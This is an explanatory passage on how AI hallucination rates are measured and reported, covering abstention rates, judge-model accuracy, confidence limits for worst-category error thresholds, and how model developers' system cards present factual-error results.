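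FACTS also shows why a report needs abstention rates. On stored knowledge, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast have almost the same accuracy, about 16%. But GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of the questions and Grok 4 Fast on 14.4%. So GPT-5 mini answered roughly 16% of the questions incorrectly, and Grok 4 Fast roughly 70% (calculated from the published rates, and possibly including a few answers the grader couldn't judge). A reader who subtracted accuracy from 100% would conclude that both models hallucinate about 84% of the time.

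The published margins account only for chance in the selection of test questions. In the document test, two judge models decide whether each answer stays within the source. On 320 answers that people had also rated, one judge agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time and the other 72%. A margin of 2 points therefore understates the uncertainty, and the evaluator should publish the judges' accuracy beside it.

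#### A limit for the worst category

When one kind of error is especially harmful, an average is a poor basis for approving a model, because a good result in one category can offset a dangerous one in another. An organisation can instead set a maximum rate that every category has to meet. It should compare this limit with the upper end of each category's confidence interval rather than the observed rate, so that a model can't pass just because the test was small.

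With a limit of 10%, GPT-5.5 would pass in four categories of the command-line test, where the upper ends are between 5.2% and 7.9%. It would fail on uncertainty, where even the lower end is 16.0%. An organisation could still use the model for questions that can be answered from the record, if it could reliably recognise them.

Verifying that a model meets a strict error limit requires a large test. If a model makes no errors in n probes, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 105 probes therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 2.9%. To show a rate below 1%, an organisation needs about 300 probes with no errors.

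The category with the worst observed score also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a model has a true hallucination rate of 10% in each of five categories, with 105 probes in each. The highest of the five observed rates will average about 13% by chance. A developer should test the worst category again with new questions before spending money on a remedy.

### What companies publish

Model developers usually report hallucinations in a *system card*, a document about a model's safety and limitations. They mostly divide the scores by the type of test or the source of the questions, rather than by the ability each question requires.

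The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows only one subsection under hallucinations, on performance in cases flagged by users. The company's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the same one. Flagged cases are useful for checking whether a new model still makes known mistakes. But users are more likely to flag bad answers than good ones, so an error rate on these cases wouldn't show how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

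Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI follows other practices that would also suit a category breakdown. It gives 95% intervals for some of its safety tests and notes when a worse result isn't statistically significant. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because graders and datasets change. It also includes a dated change log, where it reports correcting health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

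A later update shows the value of publishing exact figures. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version had higher factual error rates than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, but lower rates than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed these rates only in a chart, without figures in the text, although it published tables of the health results.

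Without the counts, readers can't tell whether each of the six increases is large enough to matter. If the measures were independent and the model hadn't changed, all six would rise by chance only once in 64 updates. But measures that score the same answers are not independent, so six increases together are weaker evidence of a real change than those odds imply.

Even with two measures, people can quote results selectively. The news site Aigazine reported results from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model. The reductions in the last column were calculated from its rounded figures.

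| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Reduction from GPT-5 / from GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 27% / 47% |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 21% / 34% |

Aigazine described the improvement as roughly 30% to 40%. A company that wanted a more impressive headline could choose 47%, and a critic could choose 21%. Naming the measure and the comparison model in advance would avoid an argument over which figure to use.

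Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which predates the company's newest models, divides its scores in more detail. According to the notes in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it gives separate scores for factual recall, facts in 12 languages and questions with false premises. On the multilingual test, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. It answered the other 33% or so correctly, so it was wrong on about 27% of the questions it attempted.

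Google's FACTS tests score accuracy separately by where the facts come from, which helps users who know whether they will supply documents or rely on search. But the image test requires both sight and general knowledge, so it doesn't isolate perception. None of these tests has a separate score for losing track of earlier input or for misjudging the effects of an action. A company that plans to let an agent change files on its servers would have to measure those two failures itself.
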